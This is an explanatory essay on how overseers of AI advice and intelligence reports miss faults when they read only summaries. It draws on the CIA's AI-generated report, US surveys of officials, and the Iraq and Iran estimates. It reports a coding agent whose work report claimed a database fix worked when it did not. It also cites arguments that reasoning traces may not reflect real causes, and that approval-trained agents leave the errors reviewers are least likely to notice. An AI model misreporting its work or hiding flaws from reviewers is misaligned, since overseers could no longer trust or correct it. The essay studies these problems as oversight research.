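# Overseeing AI advice when readers see the conclusion and not the reasoning

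## From analysis to bottom line: where a conclusion can go wrong

AI systems now give advice on questions that used to go to a human analyst, such as whether a supplier is sound or whether a software repair worked. A system that gives such advice usually produces far more text than anyone will read, with a short summary on top. The *overseer* is the person who must accept, question or reject the advice. The *bottom line* is the conclusion or recommendation offered for action, and the *analysis* is the evidence and reasoning, or the record of the work done, that should support it. Overseers read mainly the bottom line and the summary. An overseer who doesn't read the analysis won't notice when the bottom line goes further than the analysis supports, or even contradicts it.

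It is reasonable to read only the conclusion, because an overseer who redid all of the work would gain nothing by delegating it. *AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence work as this kind of delegation. Decision-makers rely on a service to observe and interpret events for them because they cannot attend another country's deliberations or watch a missile site in person. An overseer who relies on AI advice likewise saves time but depends on reasoning they do not see.

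### The CIA's first AI-generated report

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), disclosed that the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the agency had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and plans to build AI "coworkers" into the platforms its analysts use. These would triage material, flag trends, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards (the profession's rules for sound analysis) and help draft key judgments. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

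"It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said. That limit is hard to maintain for key judgments, the summary of main conclusions at the front of a National Intelligence Estimate, which is the formal joint assessment of the US intelligence agencies. Busy officials may read little else. Whoever drafts the key judgments does a good part of the thinking by choosing which findings go to the front and how firmly to word them.

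How much humans were involved in the first report is unclear. Defense One reported only that the CIA used AI to generate it. OODA Loop, in *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, wrote of a "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim. Its headline states as fact that the report was the first, but its closing paragraph says only that it "may be the first". Neither Defense One nor Semafor names the report's subject or readers, or says whether anyone checked it. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), a longer version of the Defense One story, adds that humans would stay in the process with the planned AI coworkers.

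The agency does not plan to wait until every such question has an answer. A few months later, its director, John Ratcliffe, said, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (DiMolfetta, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, 2026).

US intelligence analysts already write under rules that favour the quick reader. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees their agencies, requires "a clear main analytic message up front". It also requires analysts to support every judgment with relevant intelligence and coherent reasoning, keep the document consistent, and acknowledge significant contrary information. As Ellis describes them, the AI coworkers would check drafts against such standards and also help write the judgments being checked. If one model does both jobs,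 it may well miss the same problems when checking that it missed when drafting.

### What an AI system hands over

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text, one fragment (a "token") at a time. Most of the strongest current models write at length before they answer. They restate the question, try approaches, abandon the ones that fail and check intermediate results. This working text is called the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, says a trace may run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands.

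The overseer generally cannot read the model's raw reasoning trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that no setting returns it. Developers can instead get a *reasoning summary*, a shortened version of the trace. A different model writes the summary, and the model that did the reasoning never receives it, so it cannot correct a bad paraphrase. Anthropic's current models return the summary only if the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and supplies a summary only on request. Anthropic says it withholds the trace to prevent misuse and assures developers that summaries preserve the key ideas, but the guide gives no figure for how often they do.

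An agent is a language model that can use tools to edit files, run commands or search for documents over many steps, most of which nobody watches. A *work report* is the agent's own account of what it did and found. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied these reports in real sessions between software developers and coding agents. They observe that the report often becomes the main account of the work, because developers rarely follow each action and an agent that resumes the job later also depends on the report.

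In one of their cases, a user reported that a program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that the change "ensures tables exist" before anything tries to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent looked again and found that its code was discarding every instruction it should have run, because each block of instructions began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but the edit hadn't fixed the problem, and the user found that out only by trying the program.

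### Four steps at which support can be lost

A conclusion can first go wrong in the step from reasoning to answer, when a model weighs the evidence towards one conclusion in its trace and then gives another. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by a group of practitioners in The Cipher Brief, raises a deeper worry that a model's account of its own reasoning is not a dependable record of why it reached its conclusion. If this is right, an overseer who obtained the full trace and found that it agreed perfectly with the answer would still not know what had produced the answer.

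A conclusion can next go wrong when the work is reported, as happened with the database repair. It can go wrong again when the same model, a second model or a member of staff shortens the report into a summary. The Cipher Brief essay describes this kind of compression in ordinary intelligence work, where the alternative hypotheses, source biases and contingencies that an analyst weighed "do not travel with the document". Its writers want analysts to record each of those judgments as searchable structured data. They are building such a system and concede that they have yet to prove it over a long track record.

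The last step is from the wording to the reader's belief, and a conclusion can lose its support here even if every word is accurate. Under ODNI's standards, the customer should receive the message the analyst intended to send. The same directive defines "unlikely" as a 20 to 45% chance. An analyst can therefore write "unlikely" to mean 45% and a reader can take it to mean 20%. Both interpretations fit the definition, but the two estimates of the risk differ by more than a factor of two.

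Small losses add up over the four steps. If, for illustration, a caveat has a 90% chance of surviving each step, and the steps are independent, it has about a 66% chance of surviving all four (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Plenty of advice skips a step, though. For example, a chatbot's one-paragraph answer has no work report to shorten.

### One memo, five mismatches

A *mismatch* is a bottom line that its own analysis does not support. An invented memo helps distinguish the kinds of mismatch. A manufacturer wants to buy its electric motors from a new supplier and asks an AI system whether the supplier is safe to use. The system writes a twelve-page analysis. It estimates a 35% chance that the supplier will fail to deliver within the year, assuming that the supplier's bank renews a loan in March. Without the renewal, the chance is 70%. The evidence covers only standard motors. A clean audit and four years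 of punctual deliveries count in the supplier's favour, while two former customers left over late shipments. The system ends by advising the manufacturer to use this supplier only alongside a second one.

| Mismatch | What the analysis contains | A bottom line that departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Advice to use the supplier only alongside a second one | "Safe to use as the only supplier." |
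| Overstated certainty | A 35% chance of failure within the year | "The supplier will deliver." |
| Dropped condition | 35% if the bank renews the loan, 70% if it does not | "The chance of failure is 35%." |
| Widened scope | Evidence on standard motors alone | "The 35% estimate holds for everything the supplier makes." |
| Omitted contrary evidence | A clean audit and punctual deliveries, but also two customers lost over late shipments | "The audit and the delivery record are both good." |

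A bottom line can avoid all five in about forty words: "Use this supplier only alongside a second one. For standard motors the chance of failure this year is about 35% if its bank renews a loan in March. Its audit is clean, but two former customers left over late shipments."

The contradiction is the crudest fault. In the other rows, the bottom line may turn out to be true. Yang and colleagues likewise separate claims in work reports that the evidence contradicts from claims whose scope or certainty exceeds what the records establish, and they add that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false. This matters for how overseers learn. If the 35% is right, a manufacturer who reads "the supplier will deliver" and signs will get its motors 65% of the time. Each delivery will seem to confirm a claim that the analysis never supported, and the overseer will trust the next memo a little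 more.

Leaving out a condition can reverse a conclusion. The 35% figure comes from the analysis, but it applies only if the bank renews the loan. If the bank refuses, the supplier's chance of failure is 70%, and if the two outcomes are equally likely, the overall chance is 52.5%. A reader who sees only "35%" believes that the supplier will probably deliver, when the full analysis implies that it probably will not.

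These kinds of error are not always distinct. "The supplier is safe" contradicts the analysis if "safe" means the manufacturer needs no second source, but only overstates the certainty of the analysis if "safe" means delivery is more likely than not. A conclusion can also omit the condition, the scope and the bad news all at once by using a single vague word.

### When the analysis itself is bad

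Somebody with both texts could find each fault in the table by carefully comparing the bottom line with the analysis, even without knowing about motors or banking. That makes mismatches a good target for checking.

Now suppose that the AI system worked from accounts two years out of date, and that the current accounts would have led it to an 80% chance of failure. The bottom line still gives 35%, with its condition, scope and contrary evidence intact. Because it follows faithfully from the analysis, even a careful comparison of the two will not reveal the error. To catch it, the overseer needs something from outside the memo, such as the current accounts or an adviser who knows the trade. Opening the analysis may help if it gives the date of the accounts, but only if the reader thinks to check the date.

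Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that such errors could be serious where AI agents do research. They examine the plan to have AI agents carry out the research meant to show that the next, more capable AI system is safe. Much of that research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that because developers train the agents partly on human approval, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to notice.

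Bowkis and colleagues also describe how sound parts can lead to a bad conclusion. For example, the supplier memo might cite three favourable credit checks, each of which would miss a failing company one time in five. If the checks are independent, all three will miss it less than once in a hundred times (0.2³ = 0.008). If all three agencies relied on the same set of accounts, the chance may still be one in five. Every line of the analysis would be correct, but the confidence drawn from it would be far too high. Their argument is about safety research and is theoretical rather than based on measurement. They grant that in most fields later work reveals undetected mistakes, but an overseer who must sign this week can't wait for that work.

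### The catch rate

The *catch rate* is the share of bad bottom lines that the overseer notices before acting. A simple formula separates the ways to improve it:

C = r·d + (1 − r)·s

Here r is the chance that the reader opens the analysis, d is the chance of noticing the fault once the analysis is open, and s is the chance of noticing it from the summary alone. The first term covers readers who open the analysis and the second covers everyone else.

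The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one reader in ten opens the analysis (r = 0.1), readers who open it notice the fault six times in ten (d = 0.6), and those who read only the summary notice it one time in twenty (s = 0.05). Then C = 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105, and about nine bad bottom lines in ten get through. If twice as many readers open the analysis, C rises only to 0.16. If r stays at 0.1 but a better summary raises s to 0.3, C rises to 0.33. To reach 0.33 with the old summary, the manufacturer would need to persuade about half of its readers to open the analysis.

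This follows from the formula. Each point added to s raises the catch rate by 1 − r, or 0.9 of a point, because it helps every reader who does not open the analysis. A point added to r raises it by only d − s, or 0.55, and a point added to d by only 0.1. Even if everyone who opened the analysis read it flawlessly (d = 1), C would be no higher than 0.145. These figures don't show that improving the summary is the easier remedy. Raising s from 0.05 to 0.3 would be a sixfold improvement, and experiments are needed to find out whether any summary format can achieve it.

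The values also depend on the fault. A reader with both texts open may easily spot a contradiction, but the stale accounts could leave d at 0.1 and s at zero. C is then 0.01, and doubling r raises it to 0.02. In practice, r and s are not independent, since a summary that mentions the two lost customers may prompt a reader to open the rest. If the analysis is a raw reasoning trace that the provider withholds, r is zero and C equals s, however diligent the overseer is.

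The formula leaves out false alarms. An overseer who rejected every memo would have a catch rate of 1 but would get no benefit from the adviser, so a catch rate means little without knowing how often the same overseer rejected sound advice.

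## What senior officials read and what their staff read for them

The chance that a reader opens the analysis, r in the formula, is hard to observe from outside. The closest evidence comes from US intelligence agencies, which have asked officials what they do with the intelligence they receive.

### Two surveys of American officials

The Intelligence Producers' Council, an inter-agency group, questioned 133 officials of the Carter administration in 1980 and 234 of the Reagan administration in 1988. *Surveying Intelligence Consumers* (1989), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, compares the answers. More than 80% of the Carter officials said that their staff screened some or all of their intelligence. Nearly 65% of the Reagan officials said that their staff summarised or otherwise edited some or all of it. The article attributes the drop to the wording of the questions,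 which is probably right. The 1988 question was narrower, because an aide can screen papers without editing them, just by choosing which to pass on.

"Some or all" puts an official whose aide once trimmed a cable in the same category as one who saw only the aide's digests.

Officials in the 1988 survey also gave reasons why their staff edited, and could give more than one. Of those who answered, 66% said to reduce the length and 62% to remove irrelevant material. The base is probably the officials whose staff did edit, since 66% of the whole sample would be more than reported any editing. Half gave the reason "to identify or emphasize support for current policy concerns". The survey doesn't show whether this meant only that aides marked the passages relevant to that week's decision, or that they moved the favourable evidence to the top, which is how the supplier memo could lose its two dissatisfied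 customers.

Officials also said how useful they found each kind of material and whether they gave it at least an hour a week.

| Material (1988 survey) | Rated useful | At least an hour a week |
|---|---|---|
| Current intelligence, such as daily bulletins | 78% | 67% |
| In-depth analysis, such as National Intelligence Estimates | 74% | 39% |
| Newspapers, academic work and other outside sources | 73% | 63% |
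| Basic facts, such as biographies and military strengths | 70% | 38% |
| Raw reports, such as embassy cables | 66% | 50% |

By the article's standard, which treats gaps of less than ten points as negligible, officials found in-depth analysis about as useful as the daily bulletins, but they gave it much less time. The article's explanation is that they feared falling behind colleagues who had seen the latest news.

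The two surveys used different scales of usefulness, so to compare them the article counted half of the "somewhat useful" answers from 1988 as useful and half as not. Defense Department officials made up 32% of the first sample and 48% of the second, and only 19 people from the White House answered each time. The hours are the officials' own estimates, and they don't show what the officials read. An hour a week could go on one study from start to finish or on the key judgments of four. The survey therefore supports a low r for long analysis but doesn't give a value for it.

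A survey from March 2023 suggests that reading time has changed little. Katherine Kurata and a colleague at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, invited 299 current and former national security officials, and 86 took part. About three-quarters read intelligence daily, for at least half an hour a day. That comes to at least two and a half hours over a five-day week, within the two to eight hours that the 1989 article estimated for its own readers. The organisation invited only people its staff already knew, and some who work in secure buildings could not use the online form.

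In Kurata's survey, some 77% of officials also said they would be likely to use insights from an AI tool with access to classified material, but only 36% said they would be likely to trust those insights. So at least some officials expected to use advice they didn't trust, and half an hour a day leaves little time to check it.

### The President's Daily Brief

The President's Daily Brief is a classified digest, written mostly by CIA analysts, for the president and a limited circle of senior officials. Its forerunner first reached President Kennedy in June 1961. It had seven small pages and 14 items, most of them no more than two sentences long, as CIA director John Brennan later recalled. *First Callers* (Treverton, 2013), a study of the brief's use under three presidents, reports that by George W. Bush's presidency it ran to about a dozen pages of one- and two-page articles. Even a president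 who reads the whole brief sees only a summary, because most of the analysis stays at the agency.

Joshua Bolten, Bush's second-term chief of staff, told Treverton that analysts sometimes drew a conclusion from one small piece of evidence and left out the steps between, "maybe for purposes of brevity". Headlines can also mislead. The editors titled the item of 6 August 2001 "Bin Laden Determined to Strike US". Treverton considers the title accurate as a statement of intention. But a reader could take it to mean that an attack was imminent, whereas the 11 paragraphs below it were meant to convey that there was no specific indication of one. *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida* (PBS News, 2026) reports the release of several dozen briefs from before the attacks, so outsiders can now see more of what officials were reading at the time.

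Presidents have used the President's Daily Brief very differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Intimate Look at the President's Daily Brief (1970)* describes a 1970 memorandum in which an adviser, Andrew Marshall, told Henry Kissinger of a "widely shared suspicion" that Richard Nixon never read the Brief. George H. W. Bush, a former CIA director, read it each morning with a CIA officer in the room. Bill Clinton reportedly read it thoroughly but had little use for the oral briefing that followed. George W. Bush read along while a briefer talked.

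Donald Trump preferred oral briefings to written ones. Beth Sanner, who briefed him in his first term, told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that he "didn't read" and that she and her predecessor held two or three oral sessions a week, each lasting half an hour to an hour. A CIA history quoted in Lawfare gives the same account. The sessions became rarer in his second term. IBTimes' *Trump Has Taken Fewer Briefings Than Biden and Obama* reports that NBC counted 14 by spring 2025, compared with 55 over a similar period of his first term, 90 for Joe Biden and 63 for Barack Obama. In response to a similar count by Politico, the White House said his national security team keeps him constantly informed.

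That reply depends on who else reads the Brief. In Engelsberg Ideas' *The US President's daily dose of intelligence*, the former CIA officer David Priess writes that the Brief had two readers at one point under Nixon and more than 50 at the end of Obama's presidency. In 2025 Lillis, Atwood and Cohen of CNN reported that the Trump administration had tightly restricted access, partly because of leaks in the first term.

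### British officials and AI-derived findings

These reading habits developed around reports by human analysts. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when some of the findings come from AI. They work at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for ministers and officials, and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. Between June 2023 and January 2024, the team held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly analysts and other government staff, and ran a tabletop exercise with 16 senior officials.

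British practice is to make reports easy for the reader to interpret. Hughes and colleagues write that busy decision-makers should be able to take a report's confidence ratings "at face value". These ratings express *analytic confidence*, which is how good the basis for a judgment is, not how probable the event is. One interviewee thought that a report had "gone wrong" if its reader needed any skill to interpret it.

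The exercise used an election-security scenario in which the assessments drew on the output of an invented but technically plausible machine-learning system. Officials scrutinised this material much more than they usually scrutinise other sources. All of them were uncomfortable with a model whose workings nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to establish why. They would let an AI finding start an investigation but would not take high-stakes action on it alone.

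Kurata's respondents sounded keener, but they were answering a questionnaire and had no decision to make. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the British officials may have been more careful because they knew researchers were watching. More importantly, the officials in the exercise knew which findings came from AI. The interviewees generally agreed that a finished report would seldom need to say more than that AI had played a part, and Hughes and colleagues think some uses are too minor to mention. Officials can't give AI findings extra scrutiny if they can't identify them. The exercise also didn't test whether officials could tell a faulty finding from a sound one, only what raised their confidence in a finding.

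Hughes and colleagues also describe how technical uncertainty about a model should be summarised for senior officials. An analyst starts with several measures of the model's errors and details of its training data. The analyst reduces these to two dimensions, accuracy and consistency over time, and then to a single rating, which informs the report's wording on probability and confidence. A model that is usually right but erratic could get the same rating as one that is steadily mediocre. The official might want to treat the two differently, but would have to ask for the detail to tell them apart.

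They propose a layered product, with a main report that people without technical training can read and further information on the system's performance and limits, perhaps in an annex, available on request. American presidents may already have had something similar. The Washington Times (2015) reported that Obama's tablet edition of the Brief was believed to contain items that opened a longer analysis when tapped.

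Layering makes the analysis easier to reach, but readers still have to ask for it. In the exercise, only a minority of participants asked for more technical detail. Those with technical knowledge led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One participant admitted, "I know so little about AI". Hughes and colleagues therefore also recommend short, optional expert briefings just before high-stakes meetings. These would help officials who don't know what to ask for, but only if those officials attend.

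### How a reader of summaries can still catch an error

Officials who read only summaries can still catch errors. Before Nicaragua's 1990 election, the CIA predicted that Daniel Ortega would beat Violeta Chamorro. George H. W. Bush read the prediction and bet his briefer an ice cream cone that it was wrong. Chamorro won, and the briefer brought the ice cream the next day. Treverton retells this story from Robert Gates, who was then deputy national security adviser. Bush knew enough about foreign affairs to doubt the conclusion without reading an annex. But one remembered win doesn't show how often his doubts were misplaced, and few overseers have his experience, which included running the CIA.

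Other readers learned about the analysis by asking questions. Before the president's morning session, Gates and his superior, Brent Scowcroft, would ask the briefers about items in the Brief, with questions such as "Why do you think that?" and "Do you have any evidence for that?" James Steinberg, deputy national security adviser under Clinton, said the relationship with the briefer was "about 75 percent of the value". An official who asks such questions can find a gap in the reasoning without reading any supporting papers.

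The method is limited by what the person answering knows. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's second secretary of state, found her briefer important but noted that no briefer can be an expert on everything. According to Bolten, George W. Bush often suspected bias in an item, and the briefer, who hadn't written it, could not easily settle the question. From early 2007 the White House added "deep dives", in which the analysts responsible for a paper came to the Oval Office to defend it. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw analysis for the director of national intelligence, said in 2008 that more than 200 analysts had taken part in almost 100 sessions, where they could say directly what they did not know and what they were assuming. Nearly everyone Treverton quotes praised the sessions, but none of them says how many errors the sessions exposed.

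Officials can question an AI adviser at any hour, and it won't be intimidated by the Oval Office. Its answers help only if they describe the reasoning behind the original advice, and an overseer can't assume that they do.

An oral briefing can also leave out information that is in the written Brief. In 2020 several news organisations reported that the written Brief had included warnings of Russian bounties on American forces, while the White House said that nobody had briefed Trump on them orally. PolitiFact's account of the dispute also cited former national security adviser John Bolton's recollection that Trump did most of the talking in his briefings. Townhall's *The Only Way We Lose This Is If We Choose to Lose* (2025) quotes an NBC report that officials had discussed a video Brief in the style of a Fox News broadcast, a report that the White House and the intelligence director's staff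 attacked. The 1989 survey article had already noted the drawback that officials watching intelligence on videotape can't ask follow-up questions.

Then there are the other readers. Sanner did not worry about the days when Trump had no session, because several people in the West Wing went through the Brief daily and would have alerted him to anything urgent. A simple calculation shows how much such people could add. Take the overseer from the earlier example, whose catch rate C was 0.105, and add an aide who notices and reports a bad bottom line with probability q = 0.4, a figure invented for the purpose. If the two notice faults independently, the chance that at least one catches the error is

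1 − (1 − C)(1 − q) = 1 − 0.895 × 0.6 ≈ 0.46

The aide more than quadruples the catch rate without adding to the overseer's reading. If the overseer notices only faults that the aide would also notice, the combined catch rate is 0.4. An aide who reads the same summary as the overseer and shares the overseer's assumptions may add much less.

The aide must also be willing to report the faults they notice. If the aide in the example notices as many faults as before but reports only half of them, q falls to 0.2 and the combined catch rate drops from 0.46 to 0.28. Banco and Landay (2026), in *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, cite two former officials and one serving official who say some analysts now avoid writing assessments at odds with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. They also report that in 2025 the CIA stopped co-authoring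 the National Intelligence Council's assessments, which combine the views of the 18 intelligence agencies, and that the council now produces them more slowly. The CIA says it "participates fully" in the council's work, and an official at the intelligence director's office says output is close to its historic level.

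## How doubts are lost when an analysis is shortened

Whoever shortens an analysis for a busy official decides which doubts to keep. Three American cases are documented well enough to trace those decisions: a 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons, a 2007 estimate of Iran's nuclear programme, and a 2003 engineering briefing during the space shuttle Columbia's last flight.

### Iraq, October 2002

In September 2002, while the Bush administration was making its case for war, several Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Such estimates typically take three to six months. The intelligence agencies finished this one in under three weeks and sent it to no outside experts. The classified text was 92 pages long and began with a five-page summary. On 4 October, three days after the agencies approved it, the director of central intelligence published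 an unclassified white paper with its own key judgments. Congress was to vote on the use of force a week later.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the two versions side by side.

| Subject | Classified estimate | White paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that" most parts of the programme are larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | The same claim without "we judge that" |
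| Chemical stockpile | Probably at least 100 tonnes and possibly 500, "although we have little specific information" | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies see evidence of uranium enrichment, but the Department of Energy thinks the tubes are probably for something else | "Most intelligence specialists" think the tubes are for enrichment, and "some" think they are for conventional weapons |
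| Drones | Probably meant to deliver biological agents, though Air Force intelligence disagrees | "Most analysts" think they are probably meant to deliver biological agents |
| Attacks on the United States | Probable if the regime feared for its survival, and possible as revenge | Iraq can deliver biological agents, "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |

The intelligence officer in charge of the white paper told the committee's staff that the words "we judge" disappeared because he had asked the drafter to avoid "we". Nobody had decided whose name the paper would carry, he said, and he thought the heading "key judgments" made it clear that everything below was an assessment. But a 1998 white paper on Iraq had used "we" only once and still kept phrases such as "Iraq probably" and "the evidence strongly suggests", so the 2002 drafters could have avoided the pronoun without removing the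 doubt.

Prados (2008), in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, argues that the analysis conformed to positions officials had already taken in public. A draft of the white paper existed by July 2002, before anyone had requested the estimate. But the Senate committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the exaggerations.

The condition on attacks against the United States disappeared because the drafters left out the whole classified passage on when Iraq would use its weapons. One of them gave the committee's staff two reasons: the agencies had low confidence in those judgments, and publishing them would be "basically telling Saddam what we think he is thinking". Readers therefore learned neither the judgments nor how weak they were. Somebody also added the words about the US homeland. A committee aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were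 Made to CIA Document* said that neither the director, George Tenet, nor the official who oversaw the estimate could explain who had done it.

The word "most" hid an even split among the agencies that analyse intelligence of every kind. Four of them were involved in the dispute over the tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they probably were not. There was a majority only because two more agencies were counted, whose main job is to collect intelligence. The dissenters also included the government's own nuclear experts, at the Department of Energy. The officials responsible for the estimate said they never name dissenting agencies in public papers, because doing so could show Iraq which cover story Americans would find plausible. That is a fair reason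 for secrecy, but readers could not tell that the "some" who disagreed knew the most about centrifuges.

Most of the changes that Jessica Mathews and Jeff Miller list in the Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) made the agencies look more certain or more united than they were, or made the threat look greater. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards a more dangerous Iraq, but the paper also lists several omissions that made the white paper less alarming. For example, the drafters cut a judgment that Iraq had probably developed genetically engineered biological agents.

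Members of Congress could have read the classified text, but few did, according to Brooks Jackson of FactCheck in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*. Congressional aides who guarded the document told the Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators had read past the summary. When The Hill surveyed senators in 2007, 22 of those who had been serving in 2002 said they had read it all. Jackson suspects that this number is inflated, because by then it was embarrassing to admit not having read it. By these two counts, r, the chance that a reader opens the analysis, was between 0.06 and 0.22 for a vote on going to war.

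Bob Graham, who chaired the intelligence committee, was one of the few who read the estimate. He found it "pocked with dissent, conditions, [and] minority opinions" and voted against the war. Hillary Clinton and John McCain, who both voted for the war, were among those who later admitted they had not read it.

### Judgments that went beyond the evidence

One of the white paper's most important sentences, "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons," also appears in the classified key judgments, with no "probably" in either. Anyone who checked the white paper against the key judgments would therefore have passed the sentence as accurate. But the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the sentence overstated both what the agencies knew and what their analysts believed.

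The Iraq case therefore contains two faults. The classified estimate expressed less doubt than its evidence warranted, and the drafters of the white paper then removed doubts that the estimate did express. Comparing the two documents exposes only the second fault, so someone has to check the source reports to find the first.

The committee's staff, many of them former analysts, went back to the underlying material, starting with about 15,000 pages of assessments and source reports. They tried to ignore what had emerged since the invasion until they had finished the pre-war material. The committee concluded that most of the major key judgments "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying reporting. All the equipment cited as evidence of a revived nuclear programme also had ordinary military or industrial uses. No report the committee received said that Iraq meant to use its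 small drones to deliver chemical or biological weapons. The judgment on missiles, however, was reasonable.

The committee criticized the analysts for presenting their suspicions about Iraq as facts. It did not think it foolish of them to be suspicious, since Iraq had lied to inspectors and never fully accounted for its old weapons stocks.

The presidential commission on weapons of mass destruction reached a similar conclusion in its *Case Study* (2005) of Iraq. It found that the main assessments, except the one on missiles, were "all wrong". Almost everything the agencies had on mobile biological laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Serious doubts about him spread within the agencies after the estimate came out, but nobody told Colin Powell, the secretary of state, who was trying to remove weak claims from his speech to the United Nations.

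The commission also read some articles on Iraq from the President's Daily Brief and found the same faults, along with others caused by the format. The articles were so short that they had little space to express doubt, and the headlines had no space for it. A run of articles on one topic also gave "an impression of confirming evidence", even when they all relied on the same source.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how large that last effect can be. Suppose a reader starts at even odds that the laboratories exist, and that each report is twice as likely to appear if they exist as if they don't. Five independent reports would raise the odds to 32 to 1, or about 97%. If all five repeat one informant, the odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or about 67%. A reader can't tell which answer is right without knowing where each report came from.

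Source descriptions are easy to cut. In September 2002 the CIA gave a small group of readers a paper on Iraq's links to terrorism. It noted that information about some alleged meetings between Iraqi officials and al-Qaida came from a foreign government's intelligence service. The January 2003 version left those notes out. The Senate committee observed that its readers could not know the claims came from a government that might have been trying to influence the United States.

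### Would reading all 92 pages have been enough?

Reading the whole estimate on Iraq would have alerted senators to some of its faults. The classified text contained the Department of Energy's dissent on the tubes, the Air Force's footnote on drones and the admission about the chemical stockpile. For these faults, d in the earlier formula, the chance of noticing a fault with the analysis open, was probably high.

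Reading the full estimate instead of the summary would have done almost nothing to reveal the doubts about Curveball, the source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The full estimate treated the laboratories as real, and the commission found that it failed to convey how thin the evidence was. Even the dissents on Iraq's nuclear programme gave limited grounds for doubt. The Department of Energy rejected the argument about the aluminium tubes but agreed that Iraq was reviving the programme. The State Department's analysts saw no compelling case for a comprehensive programme, but they too saw signs of "at least a limited effort".

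Some of the caveats would even have led a careful reader further from the truth. When the authors admitted gaps in their knowledge, they sometimes suggested that Iraq was hiding still more weapons. For instance, they wrote that they were probably "seeing only a portion" of its efforts.

Outside reviewers might not have helped either. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, told the committee's staff that outside experts would have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view. He was defending the decision to skip the review, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. But it fits the committee's finding that a shared presumption of Iraqi guilt had shaped how analysts, collectors and managers read ambiguous evidence.

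Jackson also doubts that more reading would have changed many minds, and Graham's vote is only one case. If every senator had read all 92 pages, more of them would have known that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but they would still have had little reason to question the claim about biological weapons.

### Iran, November 2007

After Iraq, the National Intelligence Council required the agencies that collect intelligence to formally review any of their sources used in an estimate. It also added a box explaining terms such as "likely" and "high confidence". It resolved never to repeat the white paper, and from then on an estimate and its key judgments would have to stand on their own.

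The 2007 estimate on Iran, the most prominent product of these reforms, ran to 140 pages with 1,500 source notes. The government released the estimate's key judgments as the National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), which opens with the judgment, made "with high confidence", that "in fall 2003, Tehran halted its nuclear weapons program".

A footnote to that sentence defined the programme as designing a weapon, turning the design into a weapon, and covert work on converting and enriching uranium. The definition excluded Iran's declared civil enrichment, which had resumed in January 2006. The second half of the sentence added that Iran was "at a minimum" keeping open the option to develop nuclear weapons. According to a later bullet point, the Department of Energy and the Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire weapons programme.

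The US government was most worried about enriched uranium. It can fuel a power station, or a bomb if enriched further, and making enough of it is harder than designing the weapon. The United Nations had imposed sanctions over the enrichment that the footnote excluded. The agencies still estimated that Iran could probably have enough material for a bomb between 2010 and 2015. An attentive reader could therefore have concluded that Iran had stopped the easier part of the work but was continuing the harder part.

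*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013), a study sponsored by the CIA's history centre, describes how people read the 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, called the estimate a "great victory". Critics of the Bush administration took it as proof that the White House had exaggerated the threat. George W. Bush called its opening "eye-popping" and wrote that European, Russian and Chinese support for new sanctions faded. At the press briefing, the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, began with Iran's covert programme, but reporters wanted to know why the government had been wrong for two years.

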